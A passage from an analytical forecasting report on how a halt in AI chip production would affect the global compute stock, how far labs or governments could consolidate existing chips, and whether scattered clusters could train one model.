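| Failures | −1.3 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Running at end of year | 52 | 50 | 47 |

Failures start low and roughly double each year, because the large batch of chips from 2026 is nearing the age at which chips commonly fail. Starting from 33 million running chips and a pipeline of 20 million gives almost the same result from the end of 2027 on.

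Stopping production reduces the future stock far more by preventing growth than through the loss of existing chips. If the stock had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it would have reached about 740 million H100e by the end of 2029, 16 times as many. That trend may well not have lasted, but even if the stock had only doubled each year, it would have reached about 340 million.

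The most important uncertainty in the table is how long chips last. If their average life is three years, fewer than 30 million H100e would still be running at the end of 2029. If it is nine years, almost none would have failed, and the stock would have grown to about 58 million. Good maintenance and a supply of spares could therefore preserve more compute than the surviving factories added in those three years.

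More chips fail in a longer outage. With the five-year average, about 35 million of the original 53 million H100e would have failed by the end of 2031, five years into the outage. A modeller can treat the stock as roughly fixed for a three-year shock, as in the toy world, but not for a ten-year one. A developer hoping to gather existing chips would have the most available in the first two years.

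## Could a company or a state gather the existing chips?

Within a year of a supply shock, a leading AI company could probably control 15 to 25% of the world's running AI chips. The US government could perhaps reach 40 to 60% within two years if it were willing to override the chips' owners. A training run on the usual growth trend would have needed 3 or 4% of running chips in late 2026, so either actor could make the largest run several times bigger.

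### Moving chips within a company

The quickest source of extra training compute is a lab's own chips. Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times relied on labs reassigning these chips in its forecast that training runs would keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two while labs' total compute grew more slowly. A lab that wants more chips has to wait for other companies to make and house them, and bigger orders take longer. Epoch AI puts the wait at about half a year for up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years for a new data centre, and four to five years for a new chip factory. A lab can move its existing chips to another job without this wait because they already have a building, power and cooling.

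How long a lab can go on doing this depends on how much of its compute the largest run already takes. The essay had OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year:

yearly growth in the run's share of the lab = 5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 2.3-fold

A trend-sized training run in December 2026 would occupy 20 to 28% of OpenAI's chips for 100 days. With growth of 2.3-fold a year, a run would need 45 to 64% of those chips a year later and all of them during the second year, which fits Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's compute has actually grown about fourfold a year, so the lab has had less need to draw on the chips its largest run doesn't use, and most of that reserve is probably still there.

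After a supply shock, the reserve would shrink faster because the lab's total would hardly grow. Fivefold growth would use up all of OpenAI's chips in 9 to 12 months. If the lab kept half its chips for users, as it did in 2025, growth would have to stop after four to seven months. Chips already on order might add a month or two.

A lab might not want to gather chips for a large training run. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on chips for the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that the share of the leading company's compute used for training runs would fall from 40% in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027. The share used for research experiments would rise from 6% to 35% over the same period, because AI systems would be doing much of the research and would need chips to test their ideas. Dean describes these shares as a best guess, but if they are roughly right, a lab racing its rivals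 would be moving chips away from training when the shock came.

Labs that rent their chips also need revenue from users to pay the rent. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The company could shift chips from serving users to training for a few months, but a lab that did so for a year would struggle to pay its bills.

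Google has more room to reassign chips than any independent lab, because Google DeepMind probably uses less than half of the chips the company has running. Dean expected Google to devote 90% of its compute to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from about 30% in 2024. To reach 90%, Google would have to take chips away from its advertising systems and from cloud customers who have contracts.

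Google's behaviour in 2026 suggests that gathering existing chips is hard. It was paying SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google would have had little reason to pay a competitor that much if it could easily have freed up its own chips.

### How Anthropic rented Colossus 1

The best recent example of chips changing hands began with a shortage at Anthropic. The company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use its Claude models.

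SpaceX, meanwhile, couldn't make good use of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre it gained when it acquired xAI in February. Engineers trying to link Colossus 1 to the company's other sites ran into communication delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 instead, according to its stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026).

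In early May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and expected to get the site's 220,000 or more Nvidia chips within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The chips provided a little over 1% of the computing power then running worldwide, equal to almost a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's table of lead times shows almost no wait only for rentals under $30 million. This deal was far larger but still took only weeks, because SpaceX had already built the site.

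Anthropic said it would use the new capacity to serve subscribers, so the best example of consolidation did not directly produce a larger training run. However, adding chips for users can free other chips for research.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. That comes to about $5.30 per chip per hour. If the Colossus 2 chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the price was a little over $3 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI suspected that this included a large premium. It also said Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of the 30% rise in hourly chip prices in the first months of 2026.

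Anthropic then arranged to rent more compute, and by October it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. At the earlier price, that would rent about 1.3 million H100e, or 3 to 4% of the world's running chips.

Much of this extra capacity probably came from new chips, so it is weak evidence of what a company could gather after a shock. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Colossus 1 is better evidence because its chips were already running when Anthropic took them over.

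Prices had started to ease by December. *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (Shaw, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its asking price and Anthropic returned a batch of older chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis saw early signs of a wider cooldown and expected rising chip supply to help push prices down further in 2027. A supply shock would remove most of that new supply and probably send prices back up.

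### Would owners still rent out their chips after a shock?

Some owners would rent out their chips, but they would charge much more, and some tenants would lose chips they were already using. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is especially at risk. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. If a shock came on 1 January 2027, SpaceX could take back all of the chips by the end of May.

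Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The company also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

According to another Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that in a shortage SpaceX could cancel the contract and offer Anthropic the same chips at two to three times the price. He said Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became cheap. Palihapitiya was thinking of a shortage caused by state governors slowing the construction of data centres. A war over Taiwan would cause a much worse one, which would give SpaceX more bargaining power.

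Anthropic might not be able to pay higher prices. Its SpaceX bill would be $6.2 billion a month at double the price and $9.3 billion at triple, while its total revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Revenue was growing quickly, and Anthropic could charge its customers more in a shortage, but it would probably still struggle to keep the chips it had, let alone gather more.

Longer contracts protect tenants better, but many cover data centres that don't exist yet. After a shock, those contracts would give little protection if the supplier couldn't get chips. Of the about $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, $214 billion is under cancellable contracts or depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money.

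Anthropic's other main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have AI products of their own, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own computing needs first. But all three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they would lose something by giving it less computing power.

Rivals would bid for the chips too. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026. After a shock, they would be unable to spend most of that money on new chips, and would use some of it to bid for old ones. The richest bidders are the cloud companies, which already own most of the chips. A bidding war would favour companies that own chips over those that rent them, and Google most of all, because it has both a leading lab and a quarter of the world's chips.

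The strongest reason to expect some consolidation anyway is that owners differ in what they can do with their chips. SpaceX has been making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). An owner with a less successful model can often earn more by renting out its chips than by using them, even if all rents tripled. The smallest buyers would drop out first, and their chips would go to the labs that earned the most per chip. There are several such labs, so the market would probably concentrate chips in three or four companies rather than one.

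A company planning one enormous run would at least not need the chips for long. Renting an extra 10% of the world's running chips for 100 days would mean about 4.2 million H100e:

4.2 million × 2,400 hours × $3 ≈ $30 billion

At triple the price it would cost about $90 billion. Google or Microsoft could afford either sum, but an independent lab would need investors willing to risk that much on a single model. Epoch AI expects investors to avoid such bets and instead fund growth in steps of about tenfold, checking the returns after each one.

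### What a national project would add

A government could try to gather chips that no company could afford. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's private AI compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. At Apollo's 0.8%, that means about $244 billion a year. A congressional commission had recommended such a programme in November 2024, though Berg and Ho were not predicting that it would happen.

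They calculated the size of the run in two ways. First, they worked out what three years of spending would buy if 80% went on hardware and chip performance per dollar rose 30% a year, which gave a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100e and roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29 FLOP, lies between the two and is about 500 times the size of the largest run known when they wrote.

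Most of that 500-fold increase depends on new chips, which a supply shock would cut off, and a much smaller part comes from consolidation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. If the project then used the same fraction of its compute for its biggest run as a private lab does, that run would also be four to five times larger, an increase equal to about one year of growth.

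They expect the whole project to bring a run of this size forward by about two years. At the fourfold annual growth they take as normal, two years is a factor of 16:

16 ≈ 4 to 5 from pooling × 3 to 4 from something else

The remaining factor of three or four presumably comes from using the whole pool for one run, which no lab does with its own chips. Extra spending doesn't explain it, because Berg and Ho found that even an Apollo-sized budget would only match what private buyers were already on course to spend. So although the estimate requires many new chips, the acceleration comes mainly from how the government would use them. In principle, the government could still pool chips for one run after production had stopped.

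If the five largest American owners still hold 71% of the world's AI compute, they have 23 to 30 million H100e running at the end of 2026. A national project that started with these chips after a shock in January 2027 would have roughly as many as Berg and Ho expected theirs to finish with. At 40% of top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million H100e could perform 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

The estimate of the gain from pooling also holds up. OpenAI has about a sixth of the world's running chips, so 71% of them would be a little over four times as many as it has now. The gain will shrink if the leading labs keep increasing their shares.

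Electricity would be a smaller problem than in the original estimate. Berg and Ho assumed the hardest case, in which all 27 million H100e are in one place and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Chips left at their current sites already have power. Whether chips spread over many sites can train one model is a separate question.

Berg and Ho warn that their analysis may be too aggressive if a war over Taiwan prompts the project, because Nvidia would be less likely to supply the hardware. They add that a war might make a government push harder. Their other warnings apply even with a fixed stock of chips. Developers normally build up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time however many chips they have. Berg and Ho also note that their analysis leaves out most of the difficulty of getting the compute from its owners.

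### Could the US government compel owners to hand over compute?

The most relevant law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to fill a contract before its other orders if the government considers the contract necessary for national defence. It also lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities, though presidents have used this allocation power much less often. The Act protects companies from claims for breaking other contracts in order to comply, which would matter a lot to a cloud company with thousands of customers.

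The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover cloud computing, since renting out chips is a service and a data centre is a facility. The government could use a priority order to put a national project ahead of other customers at Amazon or Microsoft. It would still have to pay, and 20 million H100e for 100 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $144 billion, well within the annual budget that Berg and Ho imagined.

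However, taking most of a company's data centres for months would go far beyond a normal priority order. Owners would probably challenge it in court, and Congress has to renew the powers periodically. Chips that American companies keep abroad would be harder to obtain, because the host governments might want them too.

The Act's past uses don't show how far it could go. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Berg and Ho note, but mostly to obtain goods such as medical supplies. Berg and Ho discuss it only as a way to get electricity, by putting the project's orders for generating equipment ahead of others or by requisitioning power from nearby plants. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but the dispute was over military use of the company's models, not its chips.

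A government might not need to compel everyone. It could start by offering contracts to the leading labs, whose chips are already set up for large models, and during a war some might well agree. If the five largest labs provided half of their chips and kept the rest for users and other work, the government would have 19 to 26% of the world's running chips, based on the labs' shares at the end of 2025, without taking any from the cloud companies' other customers.

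### China

China's government has more power over its companies but fewer chips to gather. Dean projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 and unify it into a single national effort. That would raise the compute China devotes to advanced AI from 2 or 3% of the world's total to 12%, a four- to sixfold increase. Berg and Ho estimated about the same increase for the United States, but from a much higher base.

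The Chinese government had probably not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The *AI 2027* forecasters reviewed their predictions that summer and reasoned that they would have heard about a merger by then, though they noted that they are not experts on China. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of global AI compute, although they had little evidence either way.

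If that share is right, China had 4 to 5 million H100e running at the end of 2026, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone. It could lose some of them in a war. Dean assumes that Chinese companies use about half of the compute in a group of other countries, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, and American pressure might cut off that access. Dean estimates that the four largest Chinese technology companies owned only about 9% of the world's compute in 2024. A reasonable estimate is that the government could gather 8 to 12% of the world's compute.

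If the war spared China's chip factories, they would keep working, and after a few years their output would give China a larger share of a world stock that had otherwise stopped growing. But they would make no more than about 1 million H100e a year, so it would take several years to double China's stock.

### The largest share one actor could obtain

The ranges below are judgements for a shock at the start of 2027. The last column gives the headroom over a run that uses 3 or 4% of the world's running chips. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the actor puts every chip it obtains into one run.

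| Actor and method | Time needed | Share of the world's running chips | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab, using its own chips | Weeks | 8–16% | 2–5 times |
| Google, taking back chips from other uses | Months | 15–25% | 4–8 times |
| Leading lab, renting from others or merging | Up to a year | 20–25% | 5–8 times |
| Chinese government | Perhaps a year | 8–12% | 2–4 times |
| US government, starting with the labs | Six months | 20–40% | 5–13 times |
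| US government, compelling most owners | One to two years | 40–60% | 10–20 times |

For a lab using its own chips, the low figure assumes it leaves half of them serving users, and the high figure assumes it diverts all of them. Google's range depends on how many cloud contracts it would break. A lab that rents chips or merges starts from about a sixth of the world's chips, and could add 4 to 8 percentage points if it made several deals the size of Colossus 1 while its rivals did the same. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would give the combined company about a quarter of the world's chips.

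The US government's upper range starts from the 71% that five American companies own. Some of those chips are abroad, and others run services that a country at war would want to keep, such as hospital software or the military's own AI systems. Subtracting between a sixth and two-fifths of the 71% for these reasons leaves about 40 to 60%. The US government could gather more only by shutting down services that much of the economy depended on.

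The company estimates are better supported, because companies already rent and reassign chips on a large scale. No government has taken control of AI compute on anything like the scale in the last row, and a government might need months just to decide to do so. For a shock in 2027, a reasonable central guess is that the best-placed company would hold about 20% of the world's running chips after one year, and that a determined US government might hold about half after two.

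## Can scattered clusters train one model?

A company could train one model on scattered clusters, but it would probably be able to use only about 60% of the computing power it had gathered. Distance is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since developers already train across several buildings and have tested links as long as 1,000 km. A hastily gathered set of clusters would lose more because its chips, servers and software didn't match.

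### How sites share a training run

The usual way to spread a run over several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and all the copies start out identical. A training step then has four parts:

1. Software splits a batch of training data among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each site runs its share of the data through its copy and calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number for every parameter (adjustable value) in the model. Each number gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors on that data.
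3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same averaged change, which makes the copies identical again.

Distance and bandwidth matter in the third part. No site can begin the next step without the average, so one slow link or site leaves all the other chips idle, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains.

Bigger batches would make the exchanges less frequent, but they stop helping beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on batches of up to 63 million tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from published experiments to a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens for a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

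Chips within a site have to work together more closely, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers split individual multiplications among neighbouring chips, or put different layers on different chips, and these chips exchange results many times in every training step. Meta's engineers keep the most demanding of these exchanges inside one zone of a building and use data parallelism between buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026).

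### The traffic between two sites

Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model with 20 trillion parameters, ten times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, and each step takes 8 seconds. That is roughly the step time that Epoch AI's assumptions imply for a trend-sized run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP lasting 100 days. If each number in the gradient takes 16 bits:

traffic each way per step = 20 trillion × 16 bits = 320 terabits

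For the exchange to slow training by no more than 5%, it has to finish in 0.4 seconds:

bandwidth needed = 320 terabits ÷ 0.4 seconds = 800 terabits per second

Distance adds almost no time to each exchange, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. The main constraint is bandwidth. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, each exchange would take almost nine hours. On Epoch AI's figures, a pair of optical fibres can carry about 51 terabits per second, so 16 pairs would be enough, and long-distance cables on land can hold hundreds. The sites can also send the gradient for one layer while they calculate the next. If the whole exchange could overlap with calculation in this way, 40 terabits per second would be enough.

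Epoch AI analysed a much larger case, a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Links of 6,000 terabits per second would complete each exchange in about 0.22 seconds, and the run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In 8-bit arithmetic, the sites would have the computing power of about 10 million H100s, more than the 8 million or so that a leading company might gather after a shock.

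So neither physics nor cost rules out a run on that scale. But Epoch AI assumed new sites, chosen to fit the network and equipped with identical servers. A company gathering existing clusters would have to connect whatever sites it could get. Where there was no spare fibre, it would need permits to lay new cable, perhaps in several states.

### Runs that have crossed sites

Google has been training single models across data centres the longest. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that it trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. *Multicluster training* reports that each group of 4,096 TPUs held one copy of the model. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

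Meta has published the most detail about training across buildings. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, and since Llama 4 it has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. (Llama 4 Behemoth reportedly used only 32,000, so the larger jobs were probably for other models.) Only about 11% of the network traffic crossed between buildings, and Li and colleagues report that the GPUs stayed busy.

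They also tested worse connections and found that how engineers divide the work can matter more than the distance. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The gradient still covers every sub-network, so data parallelism is slow over a low-bandwidth link. In a test with 128 H100s and a sixteenth of the full bandwidth between clusters, putting different layers at different sites was 49% faster than data parallelism. For a model without experts, data parallelism was 28% faster than splitting the layers at the same bandwidth. Meta's software for finding the best arrangement sped up some jobs by as much as 65% compared with the company's usual settings. A team connecting unfamiliar clusters in a hurry could therefore easily lose a third of its speed by choosing a poor arrangement.

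The evidence is thinner over longer distances. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Later that year Microsoft connected its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, over a private network with 120,000 miles of fibre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network also reaches the company's older supercomputers. A developer combining existing clusters would need something similar. Neither of Microsoft's announcements includes a figure for the speed lost between sites. Meta's experience suggests that reliability gets worse with distance, since it lost data packets more than 20 times as often between its regions as within a building.

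Smaller companies can now buy such links. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling a service that joins two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The link carries 136 terabits per second over 12 strands of fibre, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). At that speed, each exchange in the two-site example above would take 2.4 seconds and slow training by up to 29%, or much less if the sites kept calculating during the exchange.

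Developers still prefer a single site when one is big enough. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, its largest training project at the time, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to the Chinese news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (第一财经, 2026). Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. If these were Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100e, far fewer than the 1.4 million a trend-sized run would use for 100 days. OpenAI gave only a minimum and didn't count the later stages of training, but the figure is a reason to suspect that the largest run is below the trend and that the headroom is therefore greater.

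### Synchronizing less often

A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps. The site then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange:

change sent by a site = parameters at the last exchange − parameters now

The sites average these changes and use the average to update a shared model, with some momentum from earlier updates. Each site then continues training from the updated model. With an exchange every 24 steps, total traffic falls 24-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also avoids traffic peaks by sending fragments of the model at different times while training continues. In the two-site example, sending one of 24 fragments per step would require about 1.7 terabits per second, compared with 40 to 800 for ordinary data parallelism.

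The newest version, from Google, lets sites train at different speeds (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

In a simulated job with 1.2 million chips, each causing one interruption a year, ordinary data parallelism spent 58% of its time on useful work if it could continue without the broken chips and 27% if it couldn't. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight independent groups of chips reached 88%. One interruption per chip per year is a harsh assumption. Meta's rate was one GPU-related failure per nine years of chip time. At that rate, a job with 1.2 million chips would stop about as often as a simulated one with 130,000, in which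 ordinary data parallelism still spent about 88% of its time on useful work. So failures alone wouldn't prevent a developer from using ordinary data parallelism for a very large run.

Another experiment resembles consolidation more directly. The researchers added computing power partway through training a 2-billion-parameter model, as a developer would if it obtained clusters one at a time. When they doubled the computing power for half of the work, training with Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% of the original time, the minimum possible. Training with ordinary data parallelism was no faster, because adding the chips took as much time as they saved.

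Models trained across distant sites have been small. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google's largest real test was a 12-billion-parameter model trained in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It trained more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same links. On benchmarks, Gemma 4 models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training.

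A 20-trillion-parameter model is about 1,700 times larger. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, but their experiments used only thousands of real chips. Other groups are still working on the basic design. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact averaging with an approximate version that handles delays better, and tests it on models of up to about a billion parameters. A developer with good fibre would therefore probably use ordinary data parallelism between its biggest sites and try DiLoCo only for the poorly connected ones.

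### Chips and servers that don't match

A company that gathers clusters will end up with several kinds of chip, mainly Nvidia's and Google's but also others such as Amazon's Trainium. Each maker has its own programming tools, so engineers would have to adapt the training program to each kind. The same model can also give slightly different results on different chips because they round numbers differently, so engineers would have to check that the results were close enough to average.

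Google has shown that two generations of its TPUs can train one model together. The slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added a further 10% of random variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the system did useful work 84% of the time. The Decoupled DiLoCo training method raised this to 100% with about the same benchmark scores. But without the method's short wait for slower groups, the average score on image tasks fell from 37% to 26%, so the wait was important even with this mild mismatch. Combining Nvidia chips with TPUs and Trainium would be harder, though Anthropic would have an advantage because it already uses all three.

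Older servers also make it harder to train a very large model. A standard H100 server connects eight chips at full speed and has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, whereas a newer Blackwell rack connects 72 chips and has over 14 terabytes. The parameters of a 20-trillion-parameter model take up 20 terabytes at 8 bits each, before counting the extra data that training needs. Two racks could hold them, but a developer would need 32 of the older servers, which would have to exchange results at every layer over a much slower network. The developer could instead train a smaller model that suits the older servers, but the new racks could handle a larger one.

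This problem is limited because chips sold before 2025 account for only about 13% of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2026. Old-style servers make up a larger share than that, since Nvidia kept selling them, but probably still well under half.

Software made for one cluster may also fail across several. According to slides by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the standard library for communication between Nvidia chips isn't designed for long-distance networks, and one server's failure typically restarts the whole job. Nvidia added support for training across data centres to its own software in 2025, so leading labs have at least a starting point.

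Finally, some owners build sites only for inference. A server answering users' questions rarely needs to exchange data with a server in another building, so the owner can spend less on the network. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of its Maia chips from 2027 as the main inference system for its own products. A shock at the start of 2027 would prevent most of that deployment, but a later one would leave more of the world's chips at sites poorly suited to pretraining.

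### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Inference sites could still contribute to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In this stage the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program, and software scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts can take much of the computing power, and the attempts don't depend on one another, so they can be split among sites.

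The sites that generate attempts send back only text, scores and a few related numbers, but they need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy of the 20-trillion-parameter model is 160 terabits and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. Attempts from a slightly outdated copy are still useful, so a site could keep working while the new copy arrived. A site could also use a different type of chip from the main training site, as long as that chip could run the model accurately. If a site failed, the developer would lose only the attempts in progress there.

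Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in very large runs to go to reinforcement learning and to generating artificial training data. The more a developer relies on these, the less it matters that its chips are scattered. However, extra chips only allow more attempts at once, so a task that takes the model several hours still takes that long.

### Training for longer

A developer short of chips can also train for longer. The nine-month limit from Epoch AI is more exactly 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Beyond that, a developer who wanted the best model by a given date would do better to start later, with better algorithms and cheaper chips. A simple formula reproduces this estimate. If a run lasts T years, its value is roughly

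T ÷ (3 × 1.35)^T

where 3 is the yearly gain from better algorithms and 1.35 the yearly gain in computing power per dollar. The value is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.715 years, which is 8.6 months.

After a supply shock, there are no better chips to wait for, so the 1.35 drops out of the formula and the best length for a training run rises to 1 ÷ ln(3) years, or about 11 months. If algorithmic progress also slowed, to twofold a year, the best length would rise to 17 months. A shock therefore makes longer runs more worthwhile while also making chips scarce.

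Extending a run from 100 days to 11 months makes it about 3.3 times larger on the same chips. A trend-sized run would then need about 420,000 H100e instead of 1.4 million, few enough for a single large data centre to supply. Developers may already be using much of this extra time, because training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would last seven or eight months and use fewer chips than if they lasted 100 days. Their total FLOP would still be the same, and so would the room for growth up to an 11-month run.

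### Preparing for a much larger run

A developer with five times as many chips would still have to work up to its largest run through smaller ones, because methods that work at one scale can fail at a larger one. Berg and Ho call these smaller runs "derisking runs" and suggest that the need for them may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

Trials use little computing power, but they take time. A two-month trial on a tenth of the chips would use less than 2% of the FLOP of an 11-month run on all of them. The developer would have to study the results before choosing the settings for the next trial, and test the connections between its new sites. For a jump of five to ten times, three to six months of preparation seems reasonable, since normal growth produces a jump of that size in 12 to 18 months. The developer could do some of this work while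 gathering chips.

### How much of the gathered power is usable?

Scattered clusters would lose usable compute in two main ways. Some chips couldn't join the run because they would be of the wrong type, in the wrong kind of server, or at a site with too little bandwidth. The chips that did join would run somewhat slower than in a single purpose-built cluster. The figures below are rough judgements for a run that is mostly pretraining, after about a year of engineering work.

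| Source of the chips | Share suitable for the run | Speed compared with one cluster | Usable computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab's own sites | 80–90% | 90–95% | 70–85% |
| A leading company, including chips from other owners | 60–80% | 80–90% | 50–70% |
| A US government project using most owners' chips | 50–70% | 75–85% | 40–60% |

A company renting clusters would pick ones that matched its own. A government taking most of the country's chips would have to accept TPUs, Trainium and inference sites too, so it would lose a larger fraction of the compute. Even so, the government might be able to use 70 to 80% of it for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning.

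Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 was more optimistic. It estimated that the best-placed company could put 26% of AI data centre capacity into one training run, by holding 33% of the total and using 80% of its share for training. The estimate accounts for chips that serve users but not for mismatched hardware. Mismatched hardware is less of a problem for a company that builds its own sites over several years than for one that gathers sites after a shock.

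A company with 20% of the world's running chips could put the equivalent of 12% into one run if 60% of their computing power were usable. That is three or four times as much as a trend-sized run would use over 100 days in late 2026. A US government project with half the world's chips, and half of their computing power usable, could use six to eight times as much as the trend-sized run. Either could make its run up to about three times larger by training for 11 months instead of 100 days.

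## What is lost when chips are moved into one training run?

A lab that enlarges its biggest training run by cutting experiments loses part of the benefit, because experiments are how it finds better algorithms. If it instead uses chips that were serving users, it loses revenue. Chips from outside the lab can enlarge both the run and the experiments, but then someone else has fewer chips.

The size of the largest training run is an incomplete measure of AI progress. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the better model, an improvement that a forecaster tracking only the largest run would have missed.

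### A model in which experiments drive progress

The clearest mathematical case for counting experiments is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). It forecasts the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

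The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures how good the algorithms are, scaled so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The product A × C is effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into Y.

The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. E is experiment compute, λ sets how much running extra experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It is a standard equation from the economics of research, with experiment compute as the only input. The researchers chose it partly because it keeps the math simple, and they say the choice is contestable.

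If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too. When algorithms improve faster than that rate, the remaining ideas get harder faster than new compute arrives, and progress slows down again. The steady rate is:

growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E

(Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so two growth rates add where the quantities themselves multiply.) Putting this into the first equation gives:

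growth in Y = γ × (growth in C + (λ/β) × growth in E)

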